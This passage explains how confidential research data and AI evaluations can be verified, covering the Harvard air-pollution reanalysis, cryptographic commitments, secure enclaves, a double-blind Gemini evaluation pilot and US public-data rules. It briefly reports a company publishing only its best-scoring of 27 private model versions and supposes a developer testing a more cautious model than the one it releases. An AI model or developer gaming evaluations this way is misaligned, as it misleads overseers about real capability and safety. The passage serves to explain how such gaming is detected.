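The reanalysis thus gave good grounds to believe that the data were genuine and the published calculations nearly right, but it did not end the argument over models. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule and colleagues, 2012) reports that Moolgavkar, who had sat on the oversight panel, was still raising objections in 2005 and 2007. He suggested that the standard model might not adjust properly for other risks, that the risk might not rise in a straight line with pollution, and that there were few observations at low levels. The institute later published an extended analysis of the Cancer Society data. According to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009), it confirmed the risks and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much more strongly linked to particles than previously thought. But it used the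 same cohort, and Krewski was again the lead author, so it was not an independent replication.

### Certifying results from restricted data

Few papers will ever get two years of work from a team of 31 people. Certification is a much smaller job. Someone outside the research team reruns the code on the confidential data and certifies that it reproduces the published numbers. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019), an article in *Science*, proposed giving this job to a specialised agency accredited by the organisations that produce the data. The French agency cascad (Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data) does this with CASD, a secure centre where researchers can use confidential French records.

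Authors send in the manuscript, a file of instructions, the code for all the tables and figures, and either the data or directions for accessing them. Under cascad's guidelines, staff first check that the package meets the requirements. For data held at CASD, the reviewer also needs permission from the authorities, notably France's committee on statistical secrecy. The reviewer then receives a copy of the same data in a secure environment separate from the author's, runs the code, and compares the output with the paper. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot.

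The certificate means that the author's code and data produce the numbers in the paper, as CASD's *call for projects* explains. It rules out misprints, tables left over from an earlier draft, and results that nobody ever computed. When the data come directly from CASD, the author also can't easily add invented rows.

Like any rerun, certification does not show that the data are true or the analysis sensible. Surgisphere's *Lancet* paper could have earned a certificate if the company had supplied a file that produced the published tables, even if no hospital had contributed data to it.

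Many economics journals do similar work through data editors, who supervise small teams, often of doctoral students, that rerun authors' code. Editors and referees separately judge the paper's scientific merit. Some journals use outside verifiers, such as cascad or the Odum Institute at the University of North Carolina, which is useful when the journal's own staff can't access the data.

A project called TRACE, short for Transparency Certified, questions whether anyone needs to rerun the code and proposes certifying the original run instead. The certificate would show that the run took place transparently and matches the deposited code and the published tables, even if nobody can publish the data. This could save a lot of work, especially for slow computations. TRACE also points out that when a service reruns code and issues a certificate, readers may not know about problems along the way,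 such as a broken script the certifier had to repair or a table they had to skip. The certificate should list such exceptions. Certifying the original run would not show whether the people in the dataset exist, and readers would have to trust whoever operates and certifies the system.

### Trusting the reviewer instead

Critics of confidential review can fairly object that it replaces trust in the researchers with trust in the reviewer, who may be careless, biased or too friendly with the people under review. People who distrusted Harvard in 1997 were asked in 2000 to trust a group in Ottawa, and the public still could not see the data.

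Joint selection partly addresses this objection. The two sides could draw up a list of nine qualified candidates, let each side strike out four, and appoint whoever is left. Neither side could then complain that the other had imposed its favourite. Joint selection would have been better in the air pollution case, where Harvard approached the institute, although including critics on the oversight panel served some of the same purpose.

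Publishing the protocol beforehand makes it harder for a reviewer to try many models and report the one that favors a client. Reviewers sometimes have good reasons to change the plan, as when Krewski's team limited some analyses and expanded others once it knew how good the data were. Readers can judge such changes only if the final report lists and explains them.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers are likely to miss different things. If each wrongly passes 20 in 100 unreliable results, and their mistakes are independent, only 4 in 100 will get past both. Two reviewers who only rerun the same code will make the same mistakes, so hiring the second adds almost nothing. Higgins's panel was more useful because it questioned the assumptions behind the reanalysis, including those of the regional models.

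A second person can also use spot checks at source to test the reviewer's work. Suppose an auditor claims to have traced 250 death certificates but made up the results for 25 of them. A second person who retraces 30 of the 250, chosen at random, has about a 97 percent chance of picking at least one of the 25. That person would see 30 confidential records, a small addition to the number already exposed.

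With these precautions, trusting the reviewer is more reasonable than trusting the original team, because the reviewer has less to gain from a particular answer and faces a real chance of being caught. The precautions do not help a scientist who thinks of a new test after the review ends. Once Krewski's team had given up the original data, anyone with a new model needed consent from the original team, whose work the model might overturn. A better agreement would leave a copy of the data in the secure facility and let later critics submit code to run on it, with an independent body deciding which requests to accept.

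## Proving a result without revealing the data

Krewski's team had to read confidential records to check the air pollution studies. Methods from cryptography and chip design let a checker establish some facts about a dataset without reading it. These methods can establish a much narrower range of facts than a human reviewer can, but they depend less on anyone's good faith.

### Publishing a fingerprint

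A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a file on a certain date without revealing them. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

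To commit to a set of test questions, an evaluator adds a long random number to the file of questions, computes the fingerprint of the two together, and publishes that fingerprint somewhere that records a date the evaluator can't alter. After the test, the evaluator gives a checker the file and the random number. If the checker computes the same fingerprint, nobody has changed the questions since that date.

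The random number is needed because people can guess short secrets. If the Duke team had published a fingerprint of each well's address without it, anyone with a list of 100,000 local addresses could have computed all their fingerprints in about a second and found the matches.

A team can also commit to many records at once and later reveal only a few. It computes a fingerprint of each record together with a separate random number, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left, and publishes it. To reveal one of 1,000 records, the team shows the record, its random number and ten other fingerprints, from which the checker can recompute the published one. The checker can therefore choose 20 records at random after the team has published its fingerprint, and the other 980 stay hidden.

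A commitment could have exposed the problem in the avacopan trial much sooner. If the developer had published a fingerprint of the locked database, the later file, with nine patients reassessed, would not have matched it. Someone would have had to explain the mismatch, although it would not have shown which assessments were right.

People can commit to invented records as easily as to real ones. They can also make many commitments and reveal only the one they like. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, recount that an AI company tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average, yet a fingerprint of the winning version would still be valid.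 To prevent this, developers would have to register every version before testing it and account for all of them afterwards.

### Counting matches between secret lists

In the spill example, the state needed to know how many spills were on both lists, but the researchers would not disclose their sites. Private set intersection lets two parties compare lists without showing them to each other. Some versions reveal which items match, but in the version that suits this dispute, the state learns only the number of matches and the length of the researchers' list.

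Both sides write every spill in the same form, such as a date and a map square, and use an agreed hash function to turn it into a number. Each side picks a secret key. The state scrambles its 40 numbers with its key and sends them to the researchers, who scramble them again with their key, shuffle them and send them back. The researchers scramble their 62 numbers and send them to the state, which scrambles them again with its key. Scrambling with the two keys gives the same result in either order, so a spill on both lists ends up as the same number. The state counts the matches, but because the researchers shuffled its list, it can't tell which spills matched.

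One way to scramble a number is to raise it to a secret power, called the key, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Suppose a spill has the number 5, the prime is 23, the state's key is 3 and the researchers' key is 7. The state computes 5³, which leaves a remainder of 10, and the researchers then compute 10⁷, which leaves 14. If the researchers go first, 5⁷ leaves 17, and the state then computes 17³, which also leaves 14. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out the keys.

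The comparison finds only exact matches. If the state dated a spill 3 May and the researchers dated it 4 May, the two entries produce unrelated numbers. Rounding all dates to the week would match these entries but might also match entries for two separate spills.

Either side can also cheat by changing its list. The state could submit one real spill and 39 made-up entries to learn from the count whether that spill was in the study. The researchers could copy entries from a public register to make their survey look more complete. An official who knows the register can confirm that the state submitted its actual register, and the researchers can commit to their list before they see it. Surgisphere could easily have defeated a comparison of hospital names by listing real hospitals, because their names are public.

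An AI evaluator could use the same method to count how many of its test questions appear in a developer's training data. The count would miss reworded questions, and the evaluator would have to trust the developer to submit all the data.

### Running agreed code in a sealed machine

Scrambled lists are enough for counting matches, but few other questions are that simple. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read, and it can run almost any program on secret data.

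The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. As Trask and colleagues explain, the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud company that inspected this memory on its own machine would find only encrypted data.

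The user also needs evidence of which program is running, which attestation provides. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the system computes that layer's fingerprint. The chip then uses its key to sign a report of all the fingerprints. Before sending any data, the user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the agreed software. The user also supplies a new random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.

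A fingerprint is useful only if the user knows what software it belongs to. Ideally, the programmers publish source code that always builds into an identical file. Anyone can then build the file and compare fingerprints, and one honest person who reports a mismatch can expose a substitution.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layer of firmware is closed and a manufacturer that colluded with the cloud company could break the protection. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) also warns that attestation doesn't rule out vulnerabilities or back doors in the attested system. Outsiders can look for these if the code is open.

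In the classic example of two parties computing with secrets, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire checks the attestation and then uploads their own balance.

An AI evaluation is harder because both the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for analysing the answers may contain trade secrets. Each side must approve the other's code, but neither wants to reveal all of its own. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code while a program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can approve code it can't read without fear that the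 code will leak the questions. The check protects only secrecy, since hidden code built entirely from approved functions could still run a different model from the one the developer named.

Enclaves may also allow tests of a model's internals. Tinfoil (2026), an enclave hosting company, describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, in which an auditor can record and steer a model's internal activity. Controls restrict what the auditor can take out of the enclave.

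### The Gemini pilot

Evaluators who test a company's model through its online interface send their questions to the company, which could train later models on them. The company can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. Alternatively, the company could hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but these are among its most valuable secrets. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could be kept private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

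OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* how its staff tried an enclave as a solution in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used an openly available model in place of Anthropic's own. According to Trask and colleagues, the model was GPT-2 and the test set was a five-row sample of a biology dataset. The trial showed that the software worked, but neither side had a real secret to protect.

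Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary "frontier class" model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one of the two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other. AVERI is a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

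| Organisation | What it supplied | What the design hid from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The model, the code to run it and the cloud service | The prompts and the model's answers |
| MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium | Unused prompts from its AILuminate safety test, for AVERI's evaluation | The model's weights |
| AVERI | Encryption of the MLCommons prompts, and staff to grade the answers | The model's weights |
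| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts for eliciting harmful content in Singapore's context | The model's weights |

OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the evaluations. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, one party starts the enclave and pays for it, but its only special power is to switch the enclave off. Each side asks for a signed report of the software. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the test so each can write code that works with the other's. They then upload the real versions, review each other's code with the secret parts blacked out, and approve it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, and they decide beforehand who will receive the output.

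No model had ever processed the MLCommons prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. Trask and colleagues do not say who graded the answers in the Singapore evaluation.

The partners published the method and its shortcomings but no safety score. According to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's report on the pilot, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. By policy, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several, including Google DeepMind.

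People graded AVERI's answers outside the enclave, so attestation could not cover the grades. Even if AVERI had published a score, a reader would have had to trust its staff's judgement or find a second grader to read the answers confidentially.

The technical report doesn't fully support Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Removing all of Google's proprietary functions from the code would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because making them required Google's private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

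AVERI was therefore relying partly on Google for evidence that Google could not read the prompts. Nothing suggests that Google read them, and it would presumably have had to tamper with the system to do so. Prompts sent through an ordinary interface, by contrast, reach the company in readable form. The pilot was a real improvement on a promise not to read the prompts, but it would be more convincing if parties independent of Google had verified the attestation and inspected the remaining code.

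Google also did not risk its most valuable model. The model it used was about a year old, judging by the July 2025 date on Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), and fitted on one graphics chip. A model with trillions of parameters would need a cluster of protected machines, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. They put the extra computing load at less than 5 percent, citing NVIDIA, which makes the chip. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the computing load.

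### Proving a score by mathematics

Enclave users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could use one to prove that a certain model got a certain score.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which prevents it from switching models later. The evaluator then sends the questions. As the developer runs the model, software expresses each step of the arithmetic, from the first multiplication to the final score, as an equation. The software also produces a proof that all the equations hold. The evaluator's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the questions and the score.

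Checking can take far less work than redoing the computation. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that matrix *A* times matrix *B* equals matrix *C*, and each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a trillion small multiplications. The evaluator can instead choose a column of 10,000 random numbers, *x*, and test whether

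*A*(*Bx*) = *Cx*

This takes about 300 million multiplications. If any entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the developer could not predict *x*. Proof systems apply similar random tests to committed numbers, so the evaluator never sees the matrices.

Producing the proof is the slow part. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reports that its system needed just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving one pass for each of 1,000 questions would take about ten days on one machine. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one pass through a model with a trillion parameters would take about 19 hours. Faster systems have probably followed, but they would need a huge speedup to compete with an enclave.

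The developer needs to see the questions to produce the proof, so the method suits public tests, or secret questions that the evaluator uses once and then retires. Once the developer has committed to the model's weights, it can't train the model on the questions. The proof can't cover grading by people. If another model does the grading, the developer has to prove that model's computation too, which takes more computing.

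### What still needs checking

All these methods can show that agreed code ran on particular inputs, but someone still has to decide whether the code and the inputs were the right ones. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an enclave as "agnostic about what gets executed".

An enclave, like a certifier who reruns code, would accept a file of invented patients, so source verification is still necessary. Hospitals could help by electronically signing each patient's record when they create it, and the enclave could reject any record without a valid signature. A company could then no longer add invented patients, though a dishonest hospital still could.

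The test may also be poor. A thousand mild questions about chemistry will produce a genuine score that is little evidence of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. Secrecy makes this harder to notice, because the developer can't object to a badly written question it has never seen. An expert who works for neither side should read the questions in confidence, along with a sample of the transcripts, to look for loopholes like those in METR's test of GPT-5.4.

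Finally, the model in the enclave may not be the model that customers use. The developer might submit a more cautious version, or change the released one a week later. If the machines that serve customers also ran in enclaves, a checker could compare the fingerprint of the weights on those machines with the fingerprint of the tested weights. The fingerprint would also need to cover the standing instructions and safety filters, since changing either can change the answers. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses the related idea of verifiable inference, which means proving how a model produced its answers. It treats this as a testing ground for giving governments and auditors the information they need while protecting secrets.

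An easier check is to run some of the test prompts on the public product. Suppose the tested version gave harmful answers to 2 percent of prompts and the released version gives them to 10 percent. Out of 200 prompts, the evaluator would expect about 4 harmful answers from the first and 20 from the second, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But the evaluator would have to send those 200 prompts through the developer's ordinary interface, and could no longer treat them as secret.

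## How much weight regulators can give to data they cannot inspect

Regulators often have to decide about a chemical or drug before anyone has checked the most important study, and sometimes nobody will ever be able to check it. One answer is to base rules only on public data. Members of Congress and both Trump administrations have tried to make versions of this idea US policy.

### The argument for public data

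Written out in full, the argument is:

1. People who must obey a rule or pay for it are entitled to examine the evidence behind it.
2. To examine a scientific finding, they must be able to reanalyze its data.
3. They can reanalyze only data that are public.
4. A regulator therefore may not base a rule on a finding whose data are not public.

It is hard to deny that the owner of a polluting factory is entitled to examine the evidence for restricting it. The people who live beside the factory have the same entitlement, and a decision to leave it alone affects them as much as a restriction affects the owner. If a regulator ignores a study because its data are closed, the neighbours can fairly ask why. Those who favour ignoring such studies can reply that a restriction uses the power of the state and inaction does not, but that reply is weaker when the state has licensed the factory.

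A finding can be well supported without reanalysis. If five teams in five countries use their own closed records and all find that a solvent damages the liver, they have tested the claim in a way that publishing one team's file would not. Reanalysis is still valuable because all five teams may have made the same doubtful adjustment, and someone with the data could find out how much this affected the results, as the reanalysts of the air pollution studies did with sulphur dioxide.

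Privacy law is a problem for the claim that only public data can be reanalyzed. The *Environmental Justice Tracker*, kept by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), points out that many public health studies use personal health data that researchers cannot release. Asking participants for new consent doesn't work for old mortality studies, because the people whose deaths the study measures can't give it. Suppose researchers enrolled 8,000 adults in the 1970s and 3,000 have since died. A public file limited to people who can still consent would contain at most 5,000 survivors and no deaths, so nobody could calculate a death rate from it. A new study with better consent forms might need 15 years of follow-up.

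Independent experts can reanalyze withheld data under restricted access. Supporters of a strict public-data rule object that whoever controls access can keep critics out, but an independent body could decide who gets access. The FDA approves drugs after its own staff analyze patient records that the public never sees, and a strict public-data rule would forbid it to rely on most of those records.

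Opponents of the argument also fear that people will use it selectively to block rules they dislike. A company can demand the data behind every study that found harm and stay quiet about the rest. Supporters reply that the same condition should apply to every study, whoever paid for it. That would help, but the condition could still affect some kinds of evidence more than others. Evidence that a pollutant harms people often comes from private medical records, while much of the other evidence about chemicals comes from laboratory animals, whose data raise no such privacy concerns. A public-data condition would therefore tend to remove the human studies and keep the animal ones.

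Requiring that data be available for inspection would exclude many studies. When the EPA defended its 2021 transparency rule, it cited an attempt to obtain the data and code behind 204 computational papers in *Science*, all published after the journal began requiring authors to share them. The attempt succeeded for 44 percent of the papers. The EPA took this as evidence that journals' policies were not enough, but it also means that a strict availability requirement would have excluded more than half of the papers.

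The public's entitlement supports the weaker conclusion that someone independent of both the researchers and the regulator should be able to test the evidence, and that the regulator should explain publicly how it treated any study that nobody could test.

### From the Shelby Amendment to the 2021 rule

In 1998, after the dispute over the Harvard air pollution data, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added a provision to a large spending bill. It required the White House budget office to ensure that "all data produced under an award will be made available to the public" through freedom-of-information requests. The budget office interpreted this narrowly in 1999. The public could request data behind published findings only if a federal agency had used them in developing an action with the force of law, and researchers could still withhold trade secrets and private medical information.

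The amendment covered federal grants to universities, hospitals and non-profits, but not studies that companies had funded themselves. A manufacturer could therefore request a university's data on its product without having to release its own. The amendment let people request data, but it did not require agencies to ignore a study if the request failed.

The House of Representatives passed several bills that would have barred the EPA from relying on studies whose data were withheld, but the Senate passed none of them. In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule requiring it to ensure that the data behind the most important studies supporting its regulations were public. A 2020 revision offered two options. The agency could use only studies whose data were public or available under restricted access, or it could use all studies but give more weight to those with data available in either way.

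In its final rule, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), EPA took the milder option. The rule applied to "pivotal science", the studies of dose and effect that drive a major regulation or an influential assessment. Data under restricted access were treated the same as public data, provided that independent experts could reanalyze them. EPA could still consider studies with little or no data access, but "will give them lesser consideration unless the Administrator grants an exemption". It would have to identify each study it gave less weight and briefly explain why.

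The National Association of Scholars, which supported the rule, points out in *Comments on EPA's Final Rule, "Strengthening Transparency"* that the EPA could still use "un-transparent data". Harvard's tracker therefore overstates the rule by describing it as limiting the EPA to studies with public data. The Administrator could exempt a study if its data were complete before 6 January 2021, if releasing them would break privacy law, or if a third party had already reanalyzed them. The Harvard air pollution study would have been eligible for an exemption because of its age and the reanalysis of its data.

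The Administrator, a political appointee, could choose whether to grant an exemption from the rule. One Administrator could have given the Harvard study full weight and the next could have given it less, with no new evidence about air pollution. The EPA rejected the charge that the rule was political, saying that "transparency assumes no political ideology". That may be true, but it doesn't address the Administrator's discretion over exemptions.

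The rule listed factors for deciding how much to reduce a study's weight, including its quality, how much other evidence supported it and how much the conclusion depended on it, but set no figure for the reduction. Suppose a large closed study finds that a pollutant raises deaths by 20 percent, with a standard error of 3 points, and a small open study finds 5 percent, with a standard error of 10 points. The usual way to combine them gives more weight to the closed study because it is more precise.

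| Weight given to the closed study | Combined estimate of extra deaths |
|---|---|
| Full | 19% |
| Half | 18% |
| One-tenth | 13% |
| None | 5% |

Halving the study's weight barely changes the estimate here, but excluding the study changes it completely. The rule could therefore have been a ban, as opponents called it, or a modest reform, as supporters called it, depending on what "lesser consideration" meant in practice.

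The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, and others sued over the EPA's rule in a federal court in Montana. The EPA had issued the rule under its "housekeeping" authority, which covers only internal procedures. On 27 January 2021 the court held that a rule about how to weigh evidence determines outcomes and so is not procedural, according to the EPA's notice removing the rule, also titled *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021). The court also postponed the rule's effective date to 5 February. Under the new Biden administration, the EPA asked the court to vacate (cancel) the rule. The court granted the unopposed request on 1 February, four days before the rule would have taken effect. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA Wipes Trump-Era Censored Science Rule from the Books* celebrated the removal of the rule's text that June.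 Because the court ruled on the EPA's legal authority, the case did not settle whether the public-data argument is sound.

### Restoring Gold Standard Science

President Trump returned to the subject on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It lists nine qualities that federal science must have, starting with "reproducible" and "transparent". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order "a sea-change in national policy" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*.

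The order's data requirement is narrower than that praise suggests. Agencies must publish the data and analyses behind influential scientific information as far as practicable, but only those "within the agency's possession", and they must respect the law and policies that protect personal and business information. If a university holds the patient records behind a study and the EPA has only the published paper, the EPA has no records to release, and the order does not forbid it to rely on the paper.

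Withholding data can still count against a study. Agencies must apply a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, and they must consider "transparency and reliability of data" when judging a study's quality, along with its design, fitness for purpose, replicability and peer review. As in 2021, agencies have no set figure for how much withheld data should count against a study.

Under the White House science office's guidance, quoted in EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), a finding is "reproducible" if independent researchers can test it by multiple methods and consistently get results that confirm or refute it. This is closer to replication than to rerunning code on the original data. A finding from closed medical records could therefore meet the definition if other teams had confirmed it with their own records.

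The same report, the EPA's first on the order, covers activities up to July 2025. The agency committed to releasing data "when feasible and consistent with applicable law" and said it keeps some data in a secure enclave to protect private information. A second report with the same title, *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), lists 11 activities between August 2025 and January 2026. They include new advisory committee charters, a plan for assessing fluoride, and a proposed change to chemical risk evaluations that would adopt the order's definition of weight of scientific evidence. None of the 11 involves giving a study less weight because its data were unavailable. The agency was still developing ways to measure whether its use of the order had any effect.

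The EPA's most consequential use of the order so far has little to do with withheld data. In spring 2026 its deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told EPA offices to review their use of more than 500 assessments by IRIS, a programme that estimates how much of a chemical people can safely be exposed to. Salon's *A huge setback* (2026), a ProPublica report, describes his memo and says the memo ended the programme. The memo appears to be *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), which cites the executive order. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the complaints in the memo include that IRIS stacked cautious assumptions, left out newer evidence and did not tailor its assessments to particular laws.

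Those complaints may have merit, but they are about judgement. Publishing every dataset behind an IRIS assessment would not settle how large a safety margin to use. A separate clause of the order covers this and discourages "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions". Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for the EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told ProPublica that anyone who wants to ignore a regulation could now point to the memo. The EPA answered that nobody may ignore a regulation and that any revision would have to go through a process with public participation.

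The clearest evidence of selective use would be two similar studies with closed data, one accepted and the other discounted because of their findings. Critics have not produced such a pair from the EPA's reports. They make a broader complaint in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026), that officials apply the "gold standard" label to evidence they like. Daniel Jernigan, who resigned from a senior post at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, pointed to Kennedy's changes to the committee that advises on vaccines. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was making sure "political agendas and ideologies never again corrupt policymaking".

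The order leaves room for selective use. A senior political appointee in each agency oversees the handling of alleged violations, agency heads can ask for waivers, and outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order. An agency could reduce suspicion by publishing a list of every study it gave less weight because the data were withheld, with the direction of each result.

### Doubtful trials and doubtful laboratories

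Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has a policy for any study that raises "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings". Reviewers send their questions to the study's authors. If the authors don't resolve them, the reviewers list the study as "awaiting classification". They leave it out of the combined result but keep it visible in the review, and they can include it later if the authors supply an answer.

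The policy treats unresolved studies as unverified. Reviewers don't have to accuse anyone of fraud, which they can rarely prove, and an author can't get a doubtful trial counted by not replying. Unlike under a public-data rule, a trial with closed records stays in the review if it shows no sign of trouble. Reviewers ask questions when they find something like an impossible average or an implausible recruitment rate.

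Setting a study aside works best when others are left. Reviewers who set aside two of twelve trials still have ten, but a regulator who sets aside the only study of a new solvent has none, and would be acting as though the study had never appeared. Cochrane's reviewers can also wait for an answer because they are summarising evidence, whereas a regulator who waits allows the solvent to stay in use.

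The FDA had to act when it lost confidence in Cetero Research, a company that tested drugs for manufacturers. Makers of generic drugs must show that their version delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original does, and Cetero's laboratory in Houston measured blood samples for many of the studies that test this. After inspections in 2010, the FDA reported some 1,900 instances in which the records named a technician who had not been in the building at the time. It also objected to how staff had run and documented tests. Cetero said that it had itself reported the problem to the agency.

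In July 2011 the FDA told manufacturers that studies the laboratory had worked on between April 2005 and June 2010 might be unreliable. Companies that had relied on them would have to repeat the studies or confirm the results, for instance by having another laboratory test stored samples. Because of the false entries, the FDA could no longer tell which measurements to believe, although the entries were not evidence that any particular drug was defective.

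Drugs that were already approved stayed on the market during the retesting. The FDA said it had no evidence that they were unsafe or ineffective. ProPublica reported in 2013 that about 100 drugs were affected, mostly generics, and that the FDA refused to name them because it considered the information commercially confidential.

Leaving the drugs on sale was reasonable, because the active ingredients had long records of use and a sudden withdrawal could have left patients without treatment. Keeping the drugs' names secret is harder to defend, since a list of them would have revealed no formulas or patient identities. Without the names, a doctor whose patient stopped responding to a generic could not know that its test results were in doubt, and outsiders could not confirm that each manufacturer had done what the FDA required.

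### When an unverified study is enough

Suppose a restriction on a chemical costs society 10 units and prevents a harm that would cost 100. If the probability of harm is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100*p*. The regulator should act when

100*p* > 10

or when the probability of harm exceeds 10 percent. It does not need to be convinced that the chemical is dangerous.

Now suppose the regulator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a chemical is harmful, and a study then reports harm. If someone verified the study, the probability would rise to 26 percent. Nobody can, and the regulator gives the study a 47 percent chance of being sound. If it is unsound, it is worthless and the probability stays at 5 percent. The regulator's estimate should therefore be

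0.47 × 26 + 0.53 × 5 ≈ 15 percent

The chance that a restriction is needed is 15 percent. That exceeds the 10 percent threshold, so the study justifies a restriction even though nobody has checked the study. The restriction should be provisional, because the estimate depends so much on whether the study is sound. In 100 cases like this one, restrictions would cost 1,000 units and doing nothing would cost 1,500. But 85 of the restrictions would be unnecessary, and the regulator should lift those as soon as it can identify them.

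A second chemical starts with a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and its manufacturer has a study that found it safe. If verified, the study would lower the probability to 5 percent, and the regulator could leave the chemical alone. The manufacturer won't let anyone see the data. With the same 47 percent chance that the study is sound, the estimate is

0.47 × 5 + 0.53 × 20 ≈ 13 percent

which is still above 10. The study has lowered the estimated risk, but not by enough to avoid a restriction. (These figures leave out anything the regulator might infer from the refusal itself.)

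The regulator trusted both studies equally and should act in both cases, but the studies need different levels of trust to change its decision. The report of harm needs only about a 24 percent chance of being sound to raise the estimate to 10 percent, while the report of safety needs a 67 percent chance to lower it to 10 percent. With these costs and starting points, undisclosed evidence can justify acting at a much lower level of trust than it can justify standing down.

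The same arithmetic can be used to value a check. If a confidential reviewer could quickly establish whether the harm study was sound, the regulator would restrict the chemical only if the study passed, and the expected cost would drop from 10 to about 7.4. For the safety study, it would drop from 10 to about 7.7. In either case, the regulator should be willing to spend up to about a quarter of the cost of the restriction on a review, provided the answer comes in time to use.

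### Is this biased towards regulation?

Under this method, an uncheckable study from a campaign group can get a product restricted, while an uncheckable study from the manufacturer can't get the restriction lifted. The manufacturer could object that this is biased, but the result depends on the costs. If the restriction costs 20 instead of 10, the regulator should restrict the product only when the probability of harm exceeds 20 percent.

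| Unverified study | Probability before | Probability after | Restriction costs 10 | Restriction costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports harm | 5% | 15% | Restrict | Do not restrict |
| Reports safety | 20% | 13% | Restrict | Do not restrict |

With the higher cost, the method favours the manufacturer in both cases. The unverified report of harm no longer justifies a restriction, though a verified one would. The second chemical was exactly at the threshold before the report, so even a weakly credible report of safety is enough to leave it unrestricted.

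The FDA's treatment of Cetero's drugs fits this pattern. The agency had lost the evidence that the generics matched the originals, but other knowledge made a serious mismatch unlikely, and withdrawing about 100 drugs would have been disruptive. If one of them had a 3 percent chance of causing serious harm, counted as a loss of 100 units, the expected loss from leaving it on sale was 3 units. If withdrawing it would have meant a loss of 10 units, leaving it on sale was the better choice.

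The charge of bias is fairer when regulators count caution twice. The decision rule already allows for the severity of the harm by setting the threshold as low as 10 percent. If an official believes the probability is 5 percent but reports 15 "to be safe", the agency will pay 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 5. The complaint that IRIS stacked cautious assumptions is of this kind, and the executive order is right to discourage the practice. Regulators should use their best estimate of the risk and let the costs determine how cautious to be.

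Regulators also must not understate the harm that acting can do. A ban on a pesticide may reduce harvests or lead farmers to use something worse, and a warning about a vaccine may lead parents to refuse it. If the 10 leaves out those effects, the threshold will be too low, and regulators will do too much damage by acting on weak reports of harm.

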